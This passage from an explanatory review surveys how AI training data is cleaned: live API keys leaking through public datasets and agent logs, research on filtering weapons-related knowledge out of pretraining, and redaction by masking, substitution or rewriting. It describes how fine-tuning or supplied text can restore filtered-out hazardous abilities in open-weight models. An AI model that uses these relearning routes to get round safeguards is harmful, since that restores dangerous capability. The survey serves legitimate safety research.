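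All four did worse on technical text than on prose, and three of them did worst on logs. Privacy Filter's small lead on code is based on 16 documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two large models, so these scores don't measure the newest ones.

A low score can come from missed secrets or from too much redaction, and it also reflects personal details such as usernames. The code, logs and terminal sessions are all synthetic because Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that public examples rarely contained anything sensitive. They did replace obviously fake strings such as "abc123". They left technical documents out of their human study because these need expert readers, so there is no human score for comparison.

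### Live keys in public datasets

Audits of real corpora avoid the problem of invented examples by counting only credentials that work. Leon scanned Common Crawl with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's open-source scanner, and found live secrets of 219 types on 2.76 million pages. Of these secrets, 63% appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times.

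Truffle Security later scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI data. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 datasets. This count is a lower bound because about a sixth of the 815,000 repositories did not scan cleanly. Many of the credentials give access to little of value. The typical MongoDB database they exposed held 2.8 megabytes and often had a name like "test". Others could be used to do serious damage, including 223 GitHub tokens with full permission to change their owners' code.

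Copying between datasets explains much of the spread, and 44% of the live secrets were in more than one dataset. In one case, someone pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation became part of WildChat, a public collection of chats, and from there the key reached 1,131 datasets.

Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on every upload to a public repository and emails the owner when it finds a working secret, but Ayrey notes that many owners never act. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 2,934 distinct tokens in the source code of 3,209 apps hosted on the site. The paper attributes these leaks to gaps in detection, though ignored warnings could account for some of them.

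### Secrets in shared agent sessions

Session logs from coding agents can contain secrets that no user typed. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identified 1,371 credential problems in agent "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and code. Of these problems, 73.5% involved logs, debugging output or replies from online services, and 18.2% were keys written into the skill's own files. A filter that reads only what the user typed would miss most such leaks.

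Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding sessions and found strings resembling credentials in 16 of them. Five distinct tokens produced 208 high-confidence matches, an average of about 42 each, so masking one occurrence of a token would leave dozens more. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, reports that people using an AI agent for security work routinely pasted live credentials into their prompts, although they knew their inputs were logged.

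Secrets can also appear in pieces. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. Replacing the detected ones with placeholders still leaked 23.5%, because a reader could reassemble values that were split or embedded in other text. Tracking each value through the whole session reduced the leakage to zero, though real sessions may split secrets in ways the test did not include.

Publishers of session data take very different precautions. *AgentLogs* covers 635,886 sessions, including the results of tool calls. Its collectors removed names and email addresses from user profiles, but the paper describes no scan of the logs for secrets. GitHub already displayed these logs publicly, but separately for each repository. For the user study in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), the researchers replaced credentials in the session data before it left participants' computers, and uploaded only the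 parts of each session they needed.

### Why deletion is not enough

If a publisher deletes the clinic's payment key from a public dataset, the key still works for anyone with an earlier copy. If the key first leaked in a program's code, removing it from the current version leaves it in older commits, the saved versions that Git keeps. A developer can rewrite that history but can't change the copies that others have made. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that users of Microsoft's Copilot could retrieve files from repositories that had been public only briefly before their owners made them private.

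Copies also build up on the developer's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps session transcripts there as plain text for 30 days by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code also saves commands that the user has permanently approved to a file, including any passwords in them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes how developers accidentally published that file with their software.

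The owner therefore has to revoke the key and issue a new one. The service then stops accepting every copy of the old key, including copies nobody knows about. Revoking the key cannot undo anything an intruder has already done, so the owner also needs to check the account's activity since the leak.

In practice, many owners never revoke their leaked keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites earlier research in which many secrets on GitHub still worked long after developers had committed them. A dataset's publisher usually can't revoke a stranger's key and may not know whose it is. Truffle Security also found it impractical to write to every owner, so it worked with service providers.

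### Limits on testing a found key

Testing a key means logging in to someone else's account. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorized access to computers, and finding a key in a public file does not mean its owner has given permission to use it. Even a brief check can carry legal risk. It can also set off the owner's security alarms or, if the tester guesses the wrong service, send the key to another company.

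According to Ayrey, Truffle Security's researchers used live credentials only to confirm that they worked and to read metadata such as the size of a database. They opened no files, changed nothing and withheld the names of the affected datasets. But the metadata included the names of storage folders, with words such as "customer" and "billing", and the researchers did not need those names to confirm that a key worked.

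Someone cleaning a dataset rarely needs to test whether a key still works, because removing a dead one does almost no harm. Testing is more useful for deciding which owners to warn first. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in settings files for agents' tools, of which only 2,117 were valid.

A failed test is also a poor reason to keep a string in the dataset. If the clinic's database accepts connections only from inside the building, "rosebud7" will fail every test from outside but still work for an intruder who gets onto the clinic's network.

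## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data

Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove from a dataset than a working password. Deleting the password removes all of it from that copy of the dataset, and the password can also be revoked, unlike a fact. If a filter removes one passage about making a pathogen more dangerous, a model may still learn the same facts from a review article or a lecture transcript, or piece them together from ordinary microbiology.

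Developers who filter out hazardous knowledge want a model that can't help someone cause serious harm, and the number of records removed is only indirect evidence of that. The direct test is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare what they can do. This requires training models from scratch, so researchers mostly use small ones.

Researchers also measure stand-ins for the dangerous skills. Many use WMDP, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. Others remove a harmless subject, such as medicine, from the training data and check how much of it the model still learns.

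### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers scored every document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold. They compared five kinds of classifier to choose one for the scoring.

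| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the text with a written policy | High |
| Fine-tuned | A small language model applies what it learned from labeled examples | Moderate |
| Holdout loss | It flags text that a model specialized in harmful content predicts much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| FastText | It weighs the words and word pairs in the text | Very low |
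| Named entities | It measures how densely names from a hazard list appear | Lowest |

The team had no labeled documents to test these classifiers on, so it generated some. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals. The harmless ones were the ordinary version's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. On this synthetic test, the prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small fine-tuned model for the scanning.

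Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of medium-sized models. They topped up the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless ability. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, so they count only the accuracy above that level:

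- Without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- With filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Share remaining: 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.67, so the model lost about 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41% if both accuracies are off by the full margin. The team also chose this threshold from several it tried, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

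If a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this rough estimate, the unfiltered model had learned about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model about 7.7%. Because the unfiltered model had learned so few, the experiment can't show how much filtering would take from a model that would otherwise learn most of them.

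### Why the better classifier made a worse filter

The team also combined the two top classifiers, using the prompted one as a second step. This combination had the best score on the synthetic test, but the model trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filtering.

The phrase "2-step" suggests that the prompted classifier checked only documents that the first step had flagged, so it could only return some of them to the training set. This helps if those documents are harmless chemistry. Here it seems to have returned the documents from which the model learned hazardous knowledge, though the slight rise above the unfiltered score could also be noise.

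Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier performed poorly because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones it was tested on, so a high score on the synthetic test may not carry over. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn what counts as harmful from examples.

The test may also have favored the prompted classifier because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was grading text that a version of itself had written. Each harmful document was also a direct answer to a hazardous question, whereas a web page may have two relevant paragraphs in the middle of a long article about something else.

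The team read samples of real documents the filter had flagged and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. This checks precision but not recall, since a hazardous document the classifier missed would never appear in such a sample. The team discovered the problem only through the trained models.

### Deep Ignorance

A much cruder filter produced a clearer result. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford built a pipeline with two stages:

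1. A blocklist looks for technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the dataset.
2. ModernBERT, a small text classifier, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove. The team had fine-tuned it on 198,184 documents, including papers that experts had labeled.

The blocklist uses only simple string searches, and less than a tenth of the data goes on to ModernBERT, which needs more compute. ModernBERT used an estimated 0.83% of the compute that went into training the language model.

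The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens of more instructive and specialized text in a final stage called "annealing". Its strong filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using ModernBERT. The weak filter used ModernBERT only for the annealing data.

| Filter | Removed from pretraining documents | Removed from annealing documents |
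| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist) | 9.36% (blocklist) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist) | 4.96% (blocklist, then ModernBERT) |

ModernBERT therefore cleared about 47% of the annealing documents that the blocklist had caught. The team accepted losing some harmless text because it preferred removing too much to missing hazardous text.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right on the biology part of WMDP, the usual test. A model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology, and some of the 5.8 points that Anthropic's filtered model kept may reflect such shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models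 did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, Circuit Breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked. Fine-tuning can restore access to knowledge that a safeguard like Circuit Breaking suppresses, but a filtered model has much less of that knowledge in the first place.

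Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers reply that the agent's user could run the same search, so the model adds less. This argument holds for finding a passage but is weaker for understanding it, which is where a novice would need help.

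Circuit Breaking did resist these open-book questions, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

To replace the hazardous knowledge with false information, the researchers also had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed these versions into the annealing data. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

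Filtering also appears to work better on knowledge than on behavior. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

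The blocklist removed about one document in twelve, and most of the words in those documents were presumably harmless. Filtering whole documents can also miss short passages from which a model can learn a surprising amount. For example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighboring subject to keep. Like Privacy Filter, their classifier reads the context on both sides of each token.

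To get labeled tokens for training the classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They picked 600 features connected with medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label could then spread to neighboring tokens, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

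The paper tested two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. For example, the classifier might flag "swallowed two antibiotic tablets" in the sentence "Tom fed the cat, swallowed two antibiotic tablets and went to bed".

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Everything except the flagged words |
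| Token removal | The sentence with a placeholder for each flagged token | Everything except the flagged words |

Loss masking keeps the medical words in the model's input, so the rest of the sentence still makes sense, but the model may learn something from them. Removing the words hides them completely but leaves a gap in the text.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

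The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less exact than it looks because it appears to extend the trend line well below the smallest model. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Compute for models trained this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest would have used only about (1,800/61)² ≈ 870 times as much compute as the smallest.

Other tests support the result, though. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams, and both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

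Token removal also made the model easier to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Imperfect labels

Filtering by token worked better than filtering by document, even though the token classifier had a lower F1 on the test set (0.89 versus 0.94). The two scores measure different tasks, so they don't predict which filter will leave less hazardous knowledge in the model.

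Labeling errors still matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the token labels and trained new models on the results. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the labels were mostly right, but further errors did less damage when the labels were already poor.

Their remedy for a mediocre classifier is to lower its threshold until it catches nearly everything, and to make up for the lost text with a larger model. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hazardous passages and 100,000 passages of neighboring science:

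| Threshold | Share removed (hazardous/science) | Hazardous passages left | Science passages left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 90%/10% | 100 | 90,000 |
| Very low | 99%/60% | 10 | 40,000 |

At the very low threshold, a large model can still learn the science from 40,000 passages, but only ten hazardous passages remain. Rathi and Radford found this pattern in experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, although heavy filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

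The argument depends on large models needing fewer examples, but that could also help them learn from the ten passages that remain. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might do so, and they can't rule it out because their results come from much smaller models than developers now release.

A token classifier trained on document-level labels filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token-level labels. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels outperformed the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the classifier that supplied its labels.

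Another approach leaves the hazardous text in the dataset and controls where the model stores what it learns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, which directs what the model learns from labeled hazardous documents into a designated set of parameters that the developer can delete before release. Unlabeled hazardous documents mostly changed the same parameters, so when the labels contained errors, the method removed hazardous knowledge more effectively than filtering did.

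The aim is to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, but the classifier detects text about medicine, so even perfect labels would not make the filter fully effective. Data that passes a content filter can still harm the model trained on it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported a comparison on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that its models got better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. It traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept general coding tasks.

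Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%, so filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%. The new training would have added 57.2 percentage points without filtering, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

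The effect may have been small because the filter missed relevant data. General programming skill may also be enough for most of the tasks, in which case no filter that keeps coding data could remove the ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had already learned about security would have carried over. The experiments at Anthropic and in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data before the model had learned anything.

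The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Maier points out that the announcement gives no details of the training data, and that outsiders can't check the comparison because the benchmark is internal. A reader would need to know how Moonshot identified the data, how much it removed and how much its filter missed. It would also help to know how quickly fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points, since anyone can modify an open-weight model.

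Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that receives little attention. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it.

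### Relearning and inference

Even if a filter works, someone with the model's weights can try to teach the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 graphics processor and costs roughly $50.

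O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but expect the data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The documents a filter removes would be very useful to an attacker, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but not those documents.

Filtering looks weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which trained a model of about 1 billion parameters after removing the most medical 20% of the text. The model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 3,000 times as many tokens. But the tests differ, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers by quickly picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough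 to answer exam questions.

Glarou and Jaggi then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. Catching up now took 2.09 million tokens, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of the text in the original training. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest attack.

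A model may also be able to infer the filtered-out information from the data that remains. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson tested Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences that excluded viruses that infect humans. They fine-tuned it on related viruses, and within 50 steps it could predict the excluded viruses' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its training data. This took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

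They also trained a simple predictor on Evo 2's internal activity, without fine-tuning Evo 2 itself. The predictor estimated the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

Wei and colleagues caution that Evo 2's estimates of mutation effects correlated at only about 0.2 with the real effects, too weakly for reliable misuse. The unfiltered model was also a different, smaller model, so the match does not show that filtering had no effect on Evo 2.

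Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison by training the same protein models with and without viral data. Removing the viral data made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss in performance on viral proteins grew with model size, up to the largest model at 3 billion parameters. A single family of viruses accounted for most of this loss.

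Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most $79, even in the largest model. Filtering had removed a real ability, but anyone with the right data could put it back. This matters most for open-weight models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can control who fine-tunes it and what text it receives.

### The cost to ordinary science

Hazardous and useful biology are closely related, so filters often damage a model's knowledge of both. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, although the threshold they chose caused no significant loss. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model lost about a third as much performance on biology questions as on medical ones, and its general knowledge hardly changed.

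A broader filter removes more of the knowledge a model should keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares two filters for keeping biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter drops only biology articles. The strict one also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because these contain some biology too. Selective Gradient Masking gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter.

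Better classifiers can reduce the amount of harmless text removed by mistake, and token filtering reduces it by removing only the harmful parts of a document. Neither method helps with knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. A vaccine researcher may need the same facts about a virus as an attacker, and even a perfect filter would withhold them from both.

For that problem, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that a developer could train the missing material back in with fairly little compute, without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues think the weakness they found could be useful, because a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted scientist is using it. Both proposals require the company to keep control of the model, so neither helps with open-weight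 models.

### A tool for censors

The methods that remove weapons knowledge would also remove knowledge of history or politics. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that filtering gives a censor unusually deep control, because a model can't repeat information it never learned. Filtering is attractive for safety because it resists tampering, but that resistance would also make censorship harder to undo.

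Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese AI companies already filter "problematic" information out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, similar to the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*. A state can also shape models it does not control. Western chatbots have shown signs of censorship when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training.

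A censor's main obstacle is cost. Filtering before training requires access to the whole training process and enough money to run it, whereas changing a chatbot's hidden instructions is easy. These requirements limit the number of potential censors but do little to restrain a government or a large AI company.

Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models and better audits, among other measures, and do not want researchers to abandon these methods. An auditor would need a filter's policy, its error rates and a sample of what it removed. Publishing that sample would give attackers hazardous text, but developers could avoid this by giving an independent auditor confidential access. They could also disclose much more without that risk. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier companies that mentioned filtering harmful content gave precise details of what they had removed,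 how much, or how they had judged the result.

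## Deleting, masking or rewriting what the filter flags

Removing tokens during training keeps a model from learning them but can leave the stored dataset as it was. Anyone who wants to publish the dataset has to change the text itself. Suppose a heating company plans to release its support chats, and one customer wrote this invented message:

> This is Nadia Brook, 555-0176. Ever since I became the lighthouse keeper on Farrow Island, my boiler shows error 4170 when the wind is in the west.

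The company's agent told her to fit a wind guard to the flue. The filter flags her name and phone number, so the company has four options.

| Treatment | What the company publishes |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the record | Nothing |
| Mask the spans with typed placeholders | "This is [NAME], [PHONE]. Ever since I became the lighthouse keeper on Farrow Island, my boiler shows error 4170 when the wind is in the west." |
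| Substitute realistic false values | "This is Carla Finch, 555-0123. Ever since I became the lighthouse keeper on Farrow Island, my boiler shows error 4170 when the wind is in the west." |
| Rewrite the text | "A customer in an exposed coastal spot gets boiler error 4170 in westerly winds." |

Deletion protects Nadia Brook best, but it also removes the advice about the flue. Masking keeps the advice, and the placeholders show what kind of detail was removed. But it also keeps the mention of the lighthouse, so her neighbors will know who wrote the message. People can remain identifiable even after every listed identifier is removed. Substitution leaves the same clue and reads more naturally, but it puts a false statement into the data. Rewriting can make the clue vaguer, but it discards the customer's own wording, which is much of the reason to collect real chats, and the model may get a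 fact wrong.

### Deleting whole conversations

The French chatbot-comparison site compar:IA deletes the whole conversation when its filter flags personal details. Visitors need no account and only tick a box that permits reuse of their data, so personal details come mainly from what they type. *compar:IA* gives three reasons for not masking these details: a mask may cover only part of a detail, it may distort the meaning, and the rest of the conversation may still identify the person. Deletion also simplifies compliance with the GDPR. The maintainers are looking into masking but will keep deletion as the default until they can control its risks.

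The filter removes about 5% of conversations, but the paper doesn't report the filter's recall, so readers can't tell how much it missed. The public reporting form helps only if someone comes across a leaked conversation among hundreds of thousands. Nobody outside the project is likely to notice a conversation that the filter deleted by mistake.

Conversations deleted from the published files remain in the raw dataset, which the maintainers upload to Hugging Face and restrict to researchers. Researchers can then study the unfiltered data, but the protection of anyone named in it depends on who gets access and what they do with their copies.

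### Masks that hide the wrong thing

Deletion would have removed a far larger share of the math-tutoring transcripts that Zhou and colleagues studied. The tutoring platform had masked them with its version of Presidio before sharing them, and 786 of the 1,000 sessions contained at least one mask, so a rule like compar:IA's would have left 214.

Masking kept the sessions but damaged their content. The researchers could not see the original text, so they used a language model to judge from the surrounding messages whether each mask had covered personal data. Of the 4,648 messages with masks, 3,015 (65%) had at least one mask that seemed to cover nothing personal. In a message about converting radians to degrees, for example, the tool had apparently mistaken the 180 in "180/pi" for a course number. More than 99% of the supposed driver's license numbers were false alarms.

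Over half of the false alarms fell in math-heavy passages, which make up 36.6% of the text and are the passages that a researcher studying math teaching would most want to read. Even with this masking, the transcripts were not safe, because the tool missed 201 messages with personal data that the model found, most of them containing names.

Zhou and colleagues then built a test set, MathEd-PII, by filling the gaps with invented details and restoring the likely numbers. Standard Presidio found 75% of the personal details in it and Gemini 3 Pro, given a plain prompt, found 76%, but Presidio's precision was 25% and Gemini's was 89%. Telling Gemini which passages were mathematical raised its F1 only from 0.818 to 0.821, so nearly all of the gain came from using a language model. A language model had also helped write the answer key, which may inflate the scores of other language models. Even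 so, Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 dates, while Gemini with the extra hint wrongly flagged 16.

### Hiding a missed name among invented ones

Placeholders make the private details that a filter missed easy to spot. If a long chat contains nine placeholders and one ordinary name, that name is obviously real. If the publisher uses invented names instead of placeholders, a reader has trouble telling which of the ten names is real.

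In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) replaced the identifiers that software flagged in 81 medical notes with invented details, then had three people read the results. The invented details concealed about 90% of the identifiers that the software had missed. If a filter has recall *r* and substitution conceals a share *h* of its misses, the share of identifiers that readers can't pick out is *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*. With 95% recall and 90% of misses concealed, that share is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 99.5%.

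More determined readers did better. In *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"*, by Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2020), four people searched 200 documents for leaked identifiers. They found 26.8% of them, and 37.2% of their guesses were right. A filter with 95% recall would miss 50 of 1,000 identifiers. At the rates in the study, readers would find about 13 of those 50 and make about 23 wrong guesses, without knowing which guesses were right.

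The other 37 are still in the file, though. Substitution protects Nadia Brook from someone browsing for any real name, but much less from someone searching for hers. Familiarity with the institution also helps an attacker. Readers who worked at the one that supplied the notes found 32% of the leaks, while outsiders found 22%.

Attackers can also use software to find identifiers that the filter missed. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, describe a "parrot attack", in which the attacker trains a detector to imitate the publisher's. If the imitation misses a name, the original probably missed it too, so the name is likely to be real. They say an attack using machine learning could expose two-thirds of the leaked identifiers.

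Most substitution tools replace a person's name with the same invented name throughout a document, which makes any real name the filter missed easy to spot. If a chat calls the customer Carla Finch 20 times and Nadia Brook once, a reader can infer that Nadia Brook is the real name. Osborne and colleagues instead gave each mention a 50% chance of repeating the previous invented name and otherwise drew a new one. They tested this on hospital notes, which often contained hundreds of identifiers, by simulating a filter that misses one identifier in 1,000. The share of documents with a leak fell from 27.1% to 0.1%.

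The team counted a leak only when the missed mentions outnumbered those of the most repeated invented value, so the result holds for an attacker who relies on such counts. They have not yet tested the method against parrot attacks or language models. A fine-tuned model extracted medical facts from the altered notes about as well as before, but varying the names makes chats poor examples of how people talk, because the customer's name keeps changing.

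Invented values can match a real person by accident, so Osborne and colleagues put a notice at the top of each file saying that any match is unintentional. Their software draws names from public lists, and an attacker who has the lists can look for names that are not on them. Stanford Medicine also uses substitution for clinical notes, with manual quality control. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* explains that the software matches the gender of a name but not the ethnicity, so an invented name may clash with the rest of a note and be recognizable as invented.

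The method is even weaker for passwords and keys, because an attacker can find one working key among 50 invented ones by trying them all.

### Rewriting and summarizing

Every sensitive detail in the hospital experiments was a span of text that a filter could replace. Many secrets aren't contained in any particular span. If an employee writes in an email that she enjoyed Tuesday's meeting at a rival company, the sensitive fact may be that the two companies are talking, which the email only implies.

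*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a different test from RedactionBench, measured how well models remove such facts. It used 514 texts, drawn from student essays, Enron emails and US government emails, and listed 8,053 single facts, or propositions, that a reader can infer from them. The researchers also wrote 187 confidentiality policies and marked which propositions each policy forbids. A model received a text with its policy and either masked words or rewrote the whole text. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which propositions a reader could still infer. Each cell below gives the percentage of forbidden propositions removed, then the percentage of other propositions kept, both rounded.

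| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 39 / 80 | 42 / 76 | 45 / 78 |
| One rewrite | 72 / 49 | 63 / 57 | 60 / 69 |
| Two rewrites | 77 / 46 | 81 / 38 | 69 / 56 |

Masking left more than half of the sensitive facts in place for all three models. Rewriting removed more of them but also removed many harmless facts. GPT-5-mini had the highest removal rate of any model tested, at 81%, but it also removed 62% of the information that the policy allowed. Some policies cover anything "strategic" or "financial", which makes the task harder than removing names and phone numbers. Newer models may do better, but a company that rewrites its chats this way can expect to lose much of what it wanted to publish.

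Rewriting can also add unsupported statements. Jeon and colleagues found that the originals didn't support 150 of 4,460 statements (3.4%) in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts, though some of these were deliberate, such as invented names. They also found that GPT-4.1-nano removed 64.1% of sensitive propositions when it had the whole text, but 55.2% when it had to rewrite each piece before seeing the next. A publisher should therefore wait until a chat has ended before rewriting it.

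A list of keywords can replace free text that contains private details. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for spotting failures of AI agents, and part of it tests whether an agent has more permissions than its job requires. Each of the 1,187 records in that part had a free-text description of the job, and some descriptions included their writers' contact details. Before publication, the team replaced every description with a sorted list of terms, keeping only words that their scanner looks for and words connected with the agent's listed tools.

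A keyword list removes everything except the words its makers chose to keep, whereas a mask removes only what somebody recognized as sensitive. From Nadia Brook's message the list might keep "boiler", "error" and "wind", and it would remove the lighthouse even if no detector would have flagged it. But the list serves only the uses its makers had in mind. The team's own scanner still works, but a new method that needs to read the descriptions can't run on the released records alone.

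Zhao and colleagues searched the released records with seven patterns, including ones for email addresses and phone numbers, and found no matches. They say this is "not a guarantee that no indirect identifier survives". Earlier public versions of the dataset included the full descriptions, which remain in the repository's history. Each record also names its public source so that others can check the benchmark, and a reader can use that reference to find the original.

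### How deletion changes the mix

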